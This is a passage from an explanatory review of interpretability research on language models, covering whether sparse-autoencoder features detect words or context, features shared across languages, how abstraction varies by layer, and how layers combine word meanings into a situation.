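2. Keep the 100 features that best separate the two kinds of text.
3. For each of these, find the tokens and the two- and three-token sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning samples.
4. Insert a few of them into the ordinary text. Some versions put three tokens at the beginning, scatter them through the passage or swap them for random words. Others insert the short sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.
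5. Measure how much the feature's activation rises, and classify the feature by the largest rise that any version produced.

Both comparisons use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation $s$. For the last step it is

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}}-\bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

The researchers call a feature token-driven if it has a statistically significant $d$ of 0.8 or more, partially token-driven if the value is from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it is from 0.2 to 0.5. They call the remaining features context-dependent.

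In the main experiments, on two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, 45% to 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven, depending on the model, layer and dataset, and 23% to 66% were fully token-driven. In the same test on two Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% were at least weakly token-driven and only 1% to 8% were fully token-driven. Ma and colleagues kept the largest effect from several attempts, so their percentages are probably on the high side.

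To test a restaurant feature in the same way, a researcher could insert "waiter", "menu" and "tip" into a passage about printers. Sentence C is a more natural version of the experiment because it uses the misleading words in a grammatical sentence about software. In one configuration, inserting the tokens at the beginning had the largest effect for about 70% of the features. The mask prevents the text that follows from influencing the feature's activation on those first tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a few words are enough to activate the feature when no earlier context contradicts them, but the feature might still not activate in a passage that has already established another subject.

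Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn cues instead of the thing they accompany. They treat an activation vector as the sum of two parts:

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$, which is spread randomly over many other directions, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. When the dictionary's directions are orthogonal, the best code under the SAE loss with penalty $\lambda$ moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those with magnitude below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

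Suppose that $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, and that $g$ is spread over 100 directions. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The coefficients of $g$ are typically about 0.1 in size, and only about 1% of them exceed 0.25 and survive. The SAE would keep most of the cue and lose nearly all of $g$, even though the two parts started out about equally large.

The argument assumes that everything other than the cue varies at random. If all restaurant meals shared a stable direction of their own, an SAE could learn it as easily as it learns a cue. The argument therefore shows how an SAE could end up with a word detector where a richer representation exists, but not that it always does.

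### Single words and small vocabularies

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens. If $A(t)$ is the sum of the feature's activations on all occurrences of token $t$, the concentration is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in \text{top }30}A(t)}{\sum_{t}A(t)}$$

They call a feature highly dependent on a few tokens if this share is above one half. In the main experiments, 30% to 78% of the 100 top-ranked features exceeded this threshold. In Gemma-3-4B, they computed the measure for all layers, and it was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

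These percentages are hundreds of times higher than the 0.12% of features in GPT-2 Small that are single-token, but the two results are compatible because a small vocabulary is a much looser criterion than one word. For example, all the activation of the feature for "waiter", "menu", "tip" and "bill" falls on those four tokens, so its concentration is 1, but no single word dominates it.

The two studies also sampled different features. Cho and colleagues counted across whole dictionaries and left out features for word pieces. Ma and colleagues looked at 100 features per layer, often out of 16,384, chosen because they were much more active on one kind of text. That choice favours detectors for words that are common in reasoning and rare elsewhere. The figure of 30% to 78% therefore applies only to features that researchers might put forward as reasoning features, not to the typical feature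 in a layer.

High concentration doesn't prove that a feature is a word detector either. A feature that is active on at most 30 different tokens in the sample scores 1 regardless of what it represents. A feature for a rare situation could easily score 1, especially if it activates only at the few positions where the situation becomes clear.

### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Token injection can show that words are enough to activate a feature. To test whether they are necessary, researchers have to remove them and keep the meaning. A paraphrase of sentence A might read "The waiter wrote down what we wanted and took away the cards that listed the dishes." A feature for the word "menu" or "order" should be inactive on this paraphrase, while a situation feature should stay active. Sentence B is a harder test because it changes the events as well as the words.

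Ma and colleagues applied a paraphrase test to the features that had come through token injection as context-dependent. They gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's typical tokens and its strongest examples, and had it propose what the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Texts that fit the proposed pattern but contain no reasoning. These counted if the feature reached at least half of its maximum activation.
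- Paraphrases of the strongest reasoning examples. These counted if the activation stayed below 5% of the maximum.

The procedure ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed. Many responded to phrases that open explanations, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". They also activated on other texts that used these openings, but not on reasoning that avoided them.

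This is strong evidence that such features don't purely detect reasoning, but weaker evidence about how well they track reasoning in everyday text, since a determined search can find exceptions even to a feature that is right most of the time. The verdict also rests on one language model, which both wrote the paraphrases and judged the results. Reasoning can be about any subject, while restaurant meals have far more in common with one another. A similar search might therefore have more trouble finding exceptions to a restaurant feature, but the experiment didn't include one.

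The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues, described earlier, is less strict. Its texts can reuse words from the feature's own examples, so a feature that detects only keywords can score well. In preliminary trials, the texts activated the feature less often when the language model writing them was also given an automatic description of the feature. One possible reason is that the descriptions were broader than the features and led the model away from the words that activated them.

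### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translating a prompt replaces nearly all its words at once. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, each time asking for the opposite of "small". They used the cross-layer transcoder described earlier to trace which features led to the answer.

The three paths were similar but not identical. Features for smallness and for opposites, active in all three languages, led to features for largeness. A separate group of features tracked the language of the prompt and helped turn the result into "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Of the 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

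The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a word similar to "small" in the language of each prompt. A detector for the English word "opposite" could not explain this result. However, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the intervention worked only at an unnatural strength, with the synonym features about four times as active as they normally are.

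The features for largeness also had stronger direct connections to English output words than to those of other languages. The example shows that a model can represent an adjective's meaning apart from the words of one language, but not that it represents what is happening in a scene.

### Where in the model languages share features

To look beyond single prompts, the same researchers translated paragraphs on many subjects and compared the features that were active anywhere in each version. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of features active on the two versions at a given layer, their overlap is

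$$\frac{|F_1\cap F_2|}{|F_1\cup F_2|}$$

The overlap between two translations of a paragraph is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. If each version activates 300 features and they share 200, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap between translations was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

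Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap between the features active on English text and on its French translation grows with the length of the text. Longer passages could increase the overlap simply by giving more features a chance to become active, whatever the passages mean. They therefore compared the first sentences of translated paragraphs with the last ones, which are not longer on average. The last sentences shared more features than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they shared fewer.

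Their preferred explanation is that the model builds up a richer representation as it reads. We would expect the same of situation features, since a meal may take several sentences to become recognisable. But a topic that gradually becomes clearer would produce the same result, and they present the work as preliminary.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the depth pattern on models that they trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They calculated what proportion $p_l$ of a feature's active passages came from each language $l$, and scored the feature by how evenly it was spread:

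$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l\log p_l$$

The score ranges from 0 for a feature that is active in only one language to 1 for a feature that is equally active in all five. A feature split evenly between two languages scores 0.43. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. This held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data. It also held in a model trained without any English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6, so the shared features can't simply be English features that the model uses for everything. The rise and fall did not appear in a small 4-layer model.

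A feature can get a high score on this measure even if the passages differ in meaning. For example, a feature for numerals or question marks could be active in all five languages and score close to 1. Comparing translations with unrelated texts, as the Anthropic researchers did, gives better evidence of shared meaning.

The evidence on early layers is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by 9 to 15 languages lie mostly in the early to middle layers, and language-specific ones in the middle to late layers. Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders on the same model and found that sharing was highest in the middle layers. Both results are consistent with late layers preparing output in a particular language. They differ on how much is shared across languages in the early layers,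 perhaps partly because the first study counts the features in each category, while the second averages a score that gives more weight to features that are often active.

Harrasse and colleagues sometimes found features even in the first layer that linked words with the same meaning in different languages, when the tokenizer had kept the words whole. Arabic words, which the tokenizer often split into small fragments, took up to three layers to reassemble.

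### What translation leaves unchanged

A feature that responds to both a text and its translation must be responding to something they share, but that may be much simpler than a situation. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that it could be grammar. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, along with linear probes for properties such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages. For each probe, they identified the 32 features that most influenced its output.

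For some properties, about half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was active on past-tense sentences in English, German, Finnish and Dutch. Removing the features that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' accuracy to near chance, 61% on average for Llama-3-8B. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 67%. So the probes depended mainly on a small group of features active in many languages.

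Sentence B is in the past tense in English and would be in French too, so a past-tense feature would respond to A, B and the translation of B. It would also respond to "rejected" and "froze" in C, so a test needs sentences that should not activate the feature as well as ones that should.

Those sentences need care in translation. In French, "serveur" can mean a waiter or a computer, "commande" can mean a restaurant order or a software command, and "menu" has both senses, so a French version of C can keep all the misleading words. In German, a waiter is a "Kellner" and the computer is a "Server", which removes much of the ambiguity, so a simple word detector could pass the test.

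A careful translation preserves a text's subject, tone, document type and individual concepts, along with details such as the number in "twenty minutes". A feature that responds to "tip", "pourboire" and "Trinkgeld" isn't tied to one language's vocabulary, but it may still detect only a single dining concept. Similarly, a report that a restaurant has gone bankrupt is about restaurants in every language, even though it doesn't describe anyone being served a meal.

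## Are the middle layers really the most abstract?

In most of the models that researchers have measured, meanings that depend on context are easiest to read in the middle layers. But the measurements don't form a simple ladder on which each layer is more abstract than the one below it. Some studies find semantic features near the bottom of the model, two separate peaks, or hardly any change with depth. Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one:

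- At which layers can a probe read a piece of information?
- At which layers does an SAE find features for it?
- Which layers compute it?
- Which layers do the most harm when they are missing?

Different methods can give different answers even about a single piece of information. Suppose layer 8 works out that sentence A is about a meal and writes this to the residual stream. A probe might be able to read it at every layer from 8 onward, and an SAE trained on layer 20 might have a feature for it. Yet removing layer 8 might change nothing, because layer 9 can work out the same thing.

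### Where probes can read meaning

One way to measure context-dependent meaning is to ask whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. "Bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for this task at every layer, using the activations at the word itself. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The pattern held across several families of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe like this could separate the two senses of "order" in sentences A and C, but it tests the meaning of one word, not of a scene.

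For whole texts, the broadest comparison is *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). It used each layer's activations as a summary of a text and tested the summaries on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This is good evidence that the last layer is a poor place to look for a text's meaning. It is weaker evidence that middle layers represent situations, because a summary that captured only the topic could do well on many tasks of this kind.

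Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the idea of a ladder more directly, with judgements of increasing complexity. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers:

| What the classifier had to judge | Example | Layers where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | "An apple" (is it edible?) | 2–7 |
| A relation between two things | "A church and organ" (are they related?) | 8–12 |
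| An analogy between four things | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

One of the two-item tests is fairly close to a test of situations. People had rated how likely they would be to find an object in a scene, for 342 pairs such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison. Bogdan gave the model short texts of the form "In a farm, a tractor" and predicted the ratings from its activations, most accurately at layer 11. The model evidently represents which things belong in which places, and does so in later layers than it represents what the things are. But the test doesn't show whether the model also recognises what is happening in a place, such as someone being served a meal in a restaurant.

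In the same tests on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the readability of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12–16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25–33. The second peak, at 31–41% of the model's depth, is about where the smaller model represents relations, so the earlier peak is the unexpected one. Bogdan suggests that the large model may have two overlapping hierarchies, one for phrases and one for the wider context, or that it may return to its first interpretation of a phrase and update it. Both explanations are speculative, but the two peaks don't fit a single progression from words to abstractions.

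The layer where information is easiest to read depends on distance in the text as well as abstraction. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after the opening phrase and read the activations at the last filler word, the classifiers could still judge the phrase better than chance, but they did best at deeper layers than before. Filler placed before the phrase made almost no difference. This is consistent with how attention works, since a later position can copy the relation between "church" and "organ" only from a layer where the model has already computed it. Information may therefore appear in a deep layer because it came from far back in the text, not because it is especially abstract.

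### How sharp are the peaks?

A study of single words shows how much the answer can depend on the method. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tried to predict 58 properties of words from the activations of ten models. The properties included how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. For each property and layer, the researchers fitted a linear model to the real ratings and another to the same ratings in shuffled order. They then subtracted one score from the other:

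$$R^2_{\text{selectivity}}=R^2_{\text{real}}-R^2_{\text{shuffled}}$$

$R^2$ measures how well the predictions match ratings not used for fitting. Subtracting the shuffled score removes the part of the score that the method would produce even if the activations carried no information about the property.

The last layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. Selectivity generally peaked in earlier layers for word frequency and similar properties than for emotional tone and concreteness, and this order was broadly similar across models. The peaks were later and more pronounced when the researchers presented each word on its own rather than in a sentence. With sentences, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum across large parts of the model.

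Even a nearly flat curve has a highest point, so reporting that a property "peaks in layer 20" can make a small difference sound as if layers specialize in different properties. The curves for words in sentences are more relevant to questions about situations, and they suggest that much of a word's meaning is available in almost every layer.

The best evidence for a real change in the middle layers comes from a test by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They built short sequences that follow a rule such as ABBA, using two sets of words with none in common. One set gives "cat dog dog cat", and the other gives "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the rules in one set and tested it on the other, where a detector for particular words would fail. In Qwen3, the probe did best in the middle layers. A second probe, which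 had to identify the token, did worse at about the same depth.

So the middle layers carried the rule more clearly and the word less clearly, as the claim about abstraction predicts. But the rule is a pattern of repetition with no content, much like the BERT factor that responds whenever a passage repeats itself.

### Does compression mean abstraction?

Some researchers look for abstraction in the overall shape of the activations instead of testing for particular information. They reason that a layer that discards differences in wording should use fewer dimensions.

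Skean and colleagues measure this with an entropy. They put the vectors for all tokens of a text into a matrix $Z$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With $p_i$ as the share of the total that belongs to direction $i$, the entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

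If four directions have equal shares, $S=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. If one direction has 97% and the others have 1% each, $S$ is about 0.17. Low entropy means the tokens lie mostly along a few directions.

In Pythia, the entropy dips clearly in the middle layers, and more deeply in larger versions of the model. But BERT has no comparable dip, and its intermediate layers still outperform its last layer on the 32 tasks, so a middle layer can be useful without one. Skean and colleagues also deepened the dip by repeating tokens in the text, so it isn't specific to meaning.

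Work on intrinsic dimension seems to point in both directions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions in which a cloud of points really varies. One can estimate it by counting neighbours. If doubling the distance from a point brings in about twice as many neighbours, the cloud is locally like a line. If it brings in four times as many, the cloud is like a surface. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula based on this idea:

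$$m_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j<k}\ln\frac{R_{ik}}{R_{ij}},\qquad \hat d=\frac{N}{m_1+\dots+m_N}$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the distance from the $i$-th of a layer's $N$ activations to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and $k$ is the number of neighbours considered. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, a 2024 paper that Bogdan cites, reported that intrinsic dimension peaks at intermediate depth, while Zhang and colleagues found that it falls in the middle layers. Both connected their findings with abstraction.

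Both measurements can be right, because intrinsic dimension depends on the texts used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues used activations from a model working through school mathematics problems, which vary much less than general text. The bigger problem is interpreting the results, because a layer can lose dimensions by discarding either exact wording or meaning, and can gain them by adding information about the context. If both a rise and a fall count as signs of abstraction, we can't use intrinsic dimension to locate it.

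### Do deeper layers match higher regions of the brain?

Neuroscientists also test for a hierarchy by recording brain activity in people listening to a story and trying to predict it from a language model's activations on the same words. Several earlier studies reported that deeper layers better predict activity in regions involved in higher-level language processing. If this were generally true, it would suggest that the brain and the model move from words to broader meaning in similar steps.

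Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, using brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Working mainly with BERT models, they fitted a linear model for each layer to predict activity in 416 brain regions. The predictions worked in all three languages, but the predictable regions hardly changed from layer to layer. Context-dependent activations didn't consistently predict better than fixed word vectors, although they explained some activity that the fixed vectors missed. Intrinsic dimension didn't follow the same curve across layers as the brain predictions.

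This counts against using brain data as evidence for a hierarchy of layers, but it is much weaker evidence that the layers are alike. The residual stream carries a lot of information about individual words from layer to layer, and Yang and colleagues think this stable information may account for much of the match. If so, predictions of brain activity would be about equally accurate across layers even in a model whose middle layers also represented what was happening in the story.

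### What sparse autoencoders find at each depth

The clearest count of how features broaden with depth comes from a model that doesn't read ordinary text. FlatASCEND is a small transformer trained on medical records. Each of its tokens stands for a coded event, such as a high result on a blood test or the use of a certain type of drug. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model, and published detailed counts for two of them:

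| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features active on only one category of event | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The categories are broad groups such as laboratory tests, medicines and diagnoses. Medical codes have an advantage over English words here, because a code's meaning doesn't change with context. The drop in single-token features resembles the one in GPT-2 Small, where almost all such features are in the first layer. But two layers aren't enough to show whether features become narrower again towards the output.

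Breadth alone doesn't make a feature abstract, but one layer-6 feature is stronger evidence of abstraction. It responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of intensive-care patients who need constant sedation while on a ventilator. That is a kind of situation, although a list of three drug codes would describe the feature equally well. Sainsbury and colleagues also warn against relying on individual features, because only 21% reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start.

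In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary language model with 26 layers. In the early layers, many of these features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, or distinguish nouns and verbs from words like "the" and "in". In the late layers, many affect the choice of the next token.

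In the middle layers, some features come in pairs that point in opposite directions and switch as the text changes subject. Their meaning depends on the text. In one passage, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member of a pair and had another language model judge which member the continuation fitted better. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with examples from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. These figures cover the pairs with the strongest steering effects, so they don't describe a typical feature.

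If this interpretation is right, a middle layer could track the current scene without a fixed feature for that type of scene. The same direction might mark the meal in one story and the court case in another. A search for a feature active on both sentence A and sentence B would miss this tracking. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the directions have an unrecognised general meaning, and their categories cover fewer than half of the very active features. They also leave out the vast majority of SAE features, which are active much more rarely.

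### Why *ScopeSAE* seems to reverse the order

One recent result appears to contradict the usual account outright. Most SAEs learn from a single layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained one SAE on activations from nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model. For each token, they chose the layer whose activation seemed to matter most to the next prediction. If $J$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token, the score for layer $\ell$ is

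$$s_\ell=\nabla_{h_\ell}J\cdot h_\ell$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_\ell}J$ measures how $J$ responds to small changes in the activation $h_\ell$. The score estimates how far $J$ would fall if the activation were set to zero. The method rescales the scores for each token and selects the layer with the highest score. Only layers 3 to 11 were candidates.

GPT-4o then sorted 100 of the resulting features into four types. For the tokens that activated them most strongly, the researchers counted which layers the method had selected:

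| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word and its variants | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A meaning shared by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| A pattern in the context, such as a comparison | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, numbers, fragments and noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

The percentages are shares of selections, not of features, so a feature with many strong examples counts for more. The apparent pattern, with meaning in early layers and punctuation in late ones, may therefore not hold for the features themselves. The row for context patterns is also based on very few features. In a check of 100 features, people assigned 8 to this type and GPT-4o assigned 6.

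The examples are also less abstract than the names of the types suggest. One feature in the second row responds to "impose", "imposition" and "enforce", and nearly all its selections come from layer 3. One in the third row responds to words such as "than" and "compared", again at layer 3. Early layers could plausibly recognise such words without understanding a passage. Bogdan also located the properties of individual objects in layers 2–7 of a different model.

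Most importantly, the score is for the whole activation, not the feature. The activation at "impose" contains the word, its position, its grammatical role and much else, any of which could explain why layer 3 scores highest. The feature might be just as easy to find at layer 8, but the SAE isn't given the layer 8 activation for that token. Zeng and colleagues don't treat the table as evidence against the usual view of what layers encode. Their result is about which activations are most closely tied to the next prediction. It would contradict the probing studies only if the layer with the strongest effect also had to have the clearest representation.

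### What happens when layers are removed

Lad and colleagues took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions for the next token. Changes near the beginning and end did the most damage, and deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Deleting a middle layer did surprisingly little damage, and swapping two middle layers usually did even less.

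Deleting a middle layer does the least harm, but this is better evidence of redundancy than of unimportance. The deletion leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, and neighbouring layers may perform similar computations. The first layer has no such backup, because it converts the embeddings into the form that every later layer depends on.

The harm done by disabling a layer can be a misleading measure of its importance. When Zeng and colleagues set each candidate layer's entire activation to zero, layer 3, the earliest candidate, ranked first for every token, because zeroing an early activation also destroys everything that later layers would have built on it. When they removed only what each layer had added to the residual stream, layer 3 ranked first for 17.5% of tokens, and layers 9, 10 and 11 for 14% to 16% each.

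Zhang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the finding that middle layers are easy to remove. They measured the size of each attention head's output as the model generated text, then scored heads by an estimate of how much information pairs of heads carry together that neither carries alone. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing them reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks more than removing random heads did, and removing low-scoring heads reduced it least.

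The two experiments differ too much to conflict. One removes a single layer and measures whether the next token stays the same, mostly on ordinary text. The other removes a growing number of selected heads and tests whether the model can still finish a chain of reasoning. Small errors add up in such a chain. If each of 20 steps independently had a 95% chance of still being correct after the heads were removed, all 20 would be correct only about 36% of the time. A model could therefore do without any one middle layer on most tokens and still need the middle layers as a group.

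Neither deletion nor an ordinary probe shows where the model *computes* something, since a probe can read what a much earlier layer wrote. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training their rule probe on the difference between a layer's output and its input:

$$\Delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

The difference contains only what the layer adds. The rules were still most readable in the middle, which is better evidence that middle layers help construct them. It isn't conclusive, because a layer can also write a new copy of something that was already there.

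### Why late layers can look like word detectors

Lad and colleagues combine their results into a hypothesis of four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve while the next token is still undecided |
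| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

The stages overlap, their boundaries are approximate, and individual tokens may follow a different path. The stages still explain why representations can become more word-like in the last layers without the model losing information about what the text means. As in re-tokenization, these layers convert what the model has computed into higher probabilities for particular tokens.

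The logit lens gives some support to this account. In the middle layers, it produces a probability distribution spread over many tokens, even though a probe can already identify which sense of a word is meant. The distribution narrows from about the midpoint. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear at around the same depth and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. After that, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them. The J-lens, covered in a later section, also distinguishes a band of middle layers.

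In a small experiment on these late neurons, Lad and colleagues took passages of 24 tokens and tried to predict, from the activations just before the final token, whether that token would end in "-ing". Groups of token-promoting neurons predicted this better than single neurons did, and in some cases better than the model's top prediction. The neurons therefore carried information about the form of a word that was not yet in the model's input.

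Sun and colleagues found something similar in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, where 114 features each promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. At least 90 of the 100 tokens that each feature affects most strongly begin with that letter. Twenty-one of these features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they make up about a fifth of the layer's very active features.

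If late layers become word-like because the model has to produce words, models with other kinds of output should behave differently. Skean and colleagues compared five image transformers. One of them, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and it too did best at an intermediate layer. The other four improved through the last layer. This makes sense for ViT, which learns to name what is in a picture, because its output is an abstract category. But BEiT and MAE, which learn to fill in hidden patches, also improved through the last layer, whereas BERT, which fills in hidden words, did not. The training task matters, but the need to produce output doesn't explain the whole pattern.

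Late word features also differ from early ones in what activates them. An early feature for "tip" is active on the word itself, while a late one might be active on the "a" in "left a", because the model predicts that "tip" comes next. The late feature may depend on the soup, the twenty-minute wait and everything else in sentence B that makes a restaurant likely. Someone who looked only at the tokens each feature promotes would miss this difference and call both of them features for the word "tip".

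## How do layers combine words into a situation?

A transformer could build a representation of a restaurant meal in four steps:

1. Early layers join word pieces and use nearby words to work out what each word means.
2. Attention copies these meanings to later positions, so that one position receives several of them.
3. MLP neurons at that position respond to the combination.
4. The result stays in the residual stream, and later layers read it from there.

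In a real model the steps overlap, because every layer contains both attention and an MLP. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, on single words or short sentences. The clearest demonstration of the whole sequence comes from a small network that works on grids of symbols instead of language.

### A unit that counts cues

The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real model. Suppose an MLP unit adds 0.8 for each restaurant cue that attention has brought to its position, subtracts 1.0, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. With $n$ cues, its output is

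$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8\,n-1.0)$$

One cue gives 0, two give 0.6 and three give 1.4. Applied to test sentences A (the meal) and C (the software fault), the unit behaves as follows:

| What the model has read | Restaurant cues | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A, up to "The server took our order" | 2 | 0.6 |
| A, up to "menus" | 3 | 1.4 |
| C, with "server", "order" and "menu" all in their computing sense | 0 | 0 |
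| C, with only "server" misread as a waiter | 1 | 0 |
| C, with all three words misread | 3 | 1.4 |

For C, the unit depends on earlier layers to represent "server" and "menu" in their computing sense. If they represent both words in their restaurant sense instead, the unit responds as strongly to the frozen menu bar as to the meal and cannot correct the mistake. Because of the subtraction, the unit still gives the right answer if only one of the words is wrong. This helps with "server", which is still ambiguous when the model processes it.

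The number subtracted determines how many cues are needed to activate the unit. One cue would be enough if the number were 0.5, as in a logical OR, while three would be needed if it were 2.0.

Counting cues with attention is harder than the formula implies, because a head's weights sum to one. A head that attends only to restaurant cues outputs their average, which can be as large for one cue as for three. Adding cues up requires either different heads for different cues or one head that puts most of its weight on an uninformative token and shifts a little to each cue.

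### When does a word get its meaning?

Models join word pieces in very early layers. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), attention in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) writes a small signal to the second token of a word. The signal depends on which token came first. The layer's MLP then combines it with the second token's own embedding to represent the whole word. Setting that MLP's output to zero lowered the study's score for a well-formed word from 0.95 to 0.78, while removing an MLP after layer 3 barely changed it. The researchers also scaled the MLP's output from zero to four times its normal size and concluded that it works gradually, not like a switch. The toy unit's sharp threshold therefore doesn't describe a whole MLP well, because an MLP adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons.

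Choosing between the senses of a word takes more layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two senses became most distinct in the middle layers and then grew partly similar again, although the models' predictions for them differed most in the final layers. Swapping activations between contexts showed that the smaller differences in late layers still determine the output. Early layers therefore only begin to separate the senses.

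Timing matters because a later position can copy only what the vector at "menu" contains in the layer where it reads that vector. If the vector acquires its computing sense in layer 15 but the later position reads it in layer 10, the later position gets ambiguous or wrong information. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that many misreadings by language models arise this way.

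Tests of the idea mainly used an instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. A typical prompt contained a clue and an ambiguous word, as in "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." One version of the prompt asked whether the bank was a geographical feature, and another asked whether it was a financial institution. The model had to answer both questions correctly, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt made the model much less accurate.

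Several experiments point to timing as a cause:

- The researchers inserted the vector for the ambiguous word into another prompt that asked the model to describe it. When the original text contained unrelated sentences, the correct sense appeared at later layers.
- They prevented the model from attending to the clue in blocks of five layers. Accuracy fell only when the block was in the first half of the model.
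- They took the vector for the ambiguous word from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one. The model then answered more questions correctly, even when they held the vector fixed through the layers in between so that it received no extra processing. Random changes to the vector helped far less.

Inserting the vectors shows that making a word's meaning available earlier *can* repair an error. It doesn't show how often timing causes errors, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked. Still, a real model can fail in the same way as the toy unit. It can work out the right sense of a word and still give the wrong answer, because later positions read the word before that sense was ready.

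### Attention heads that copy meanings

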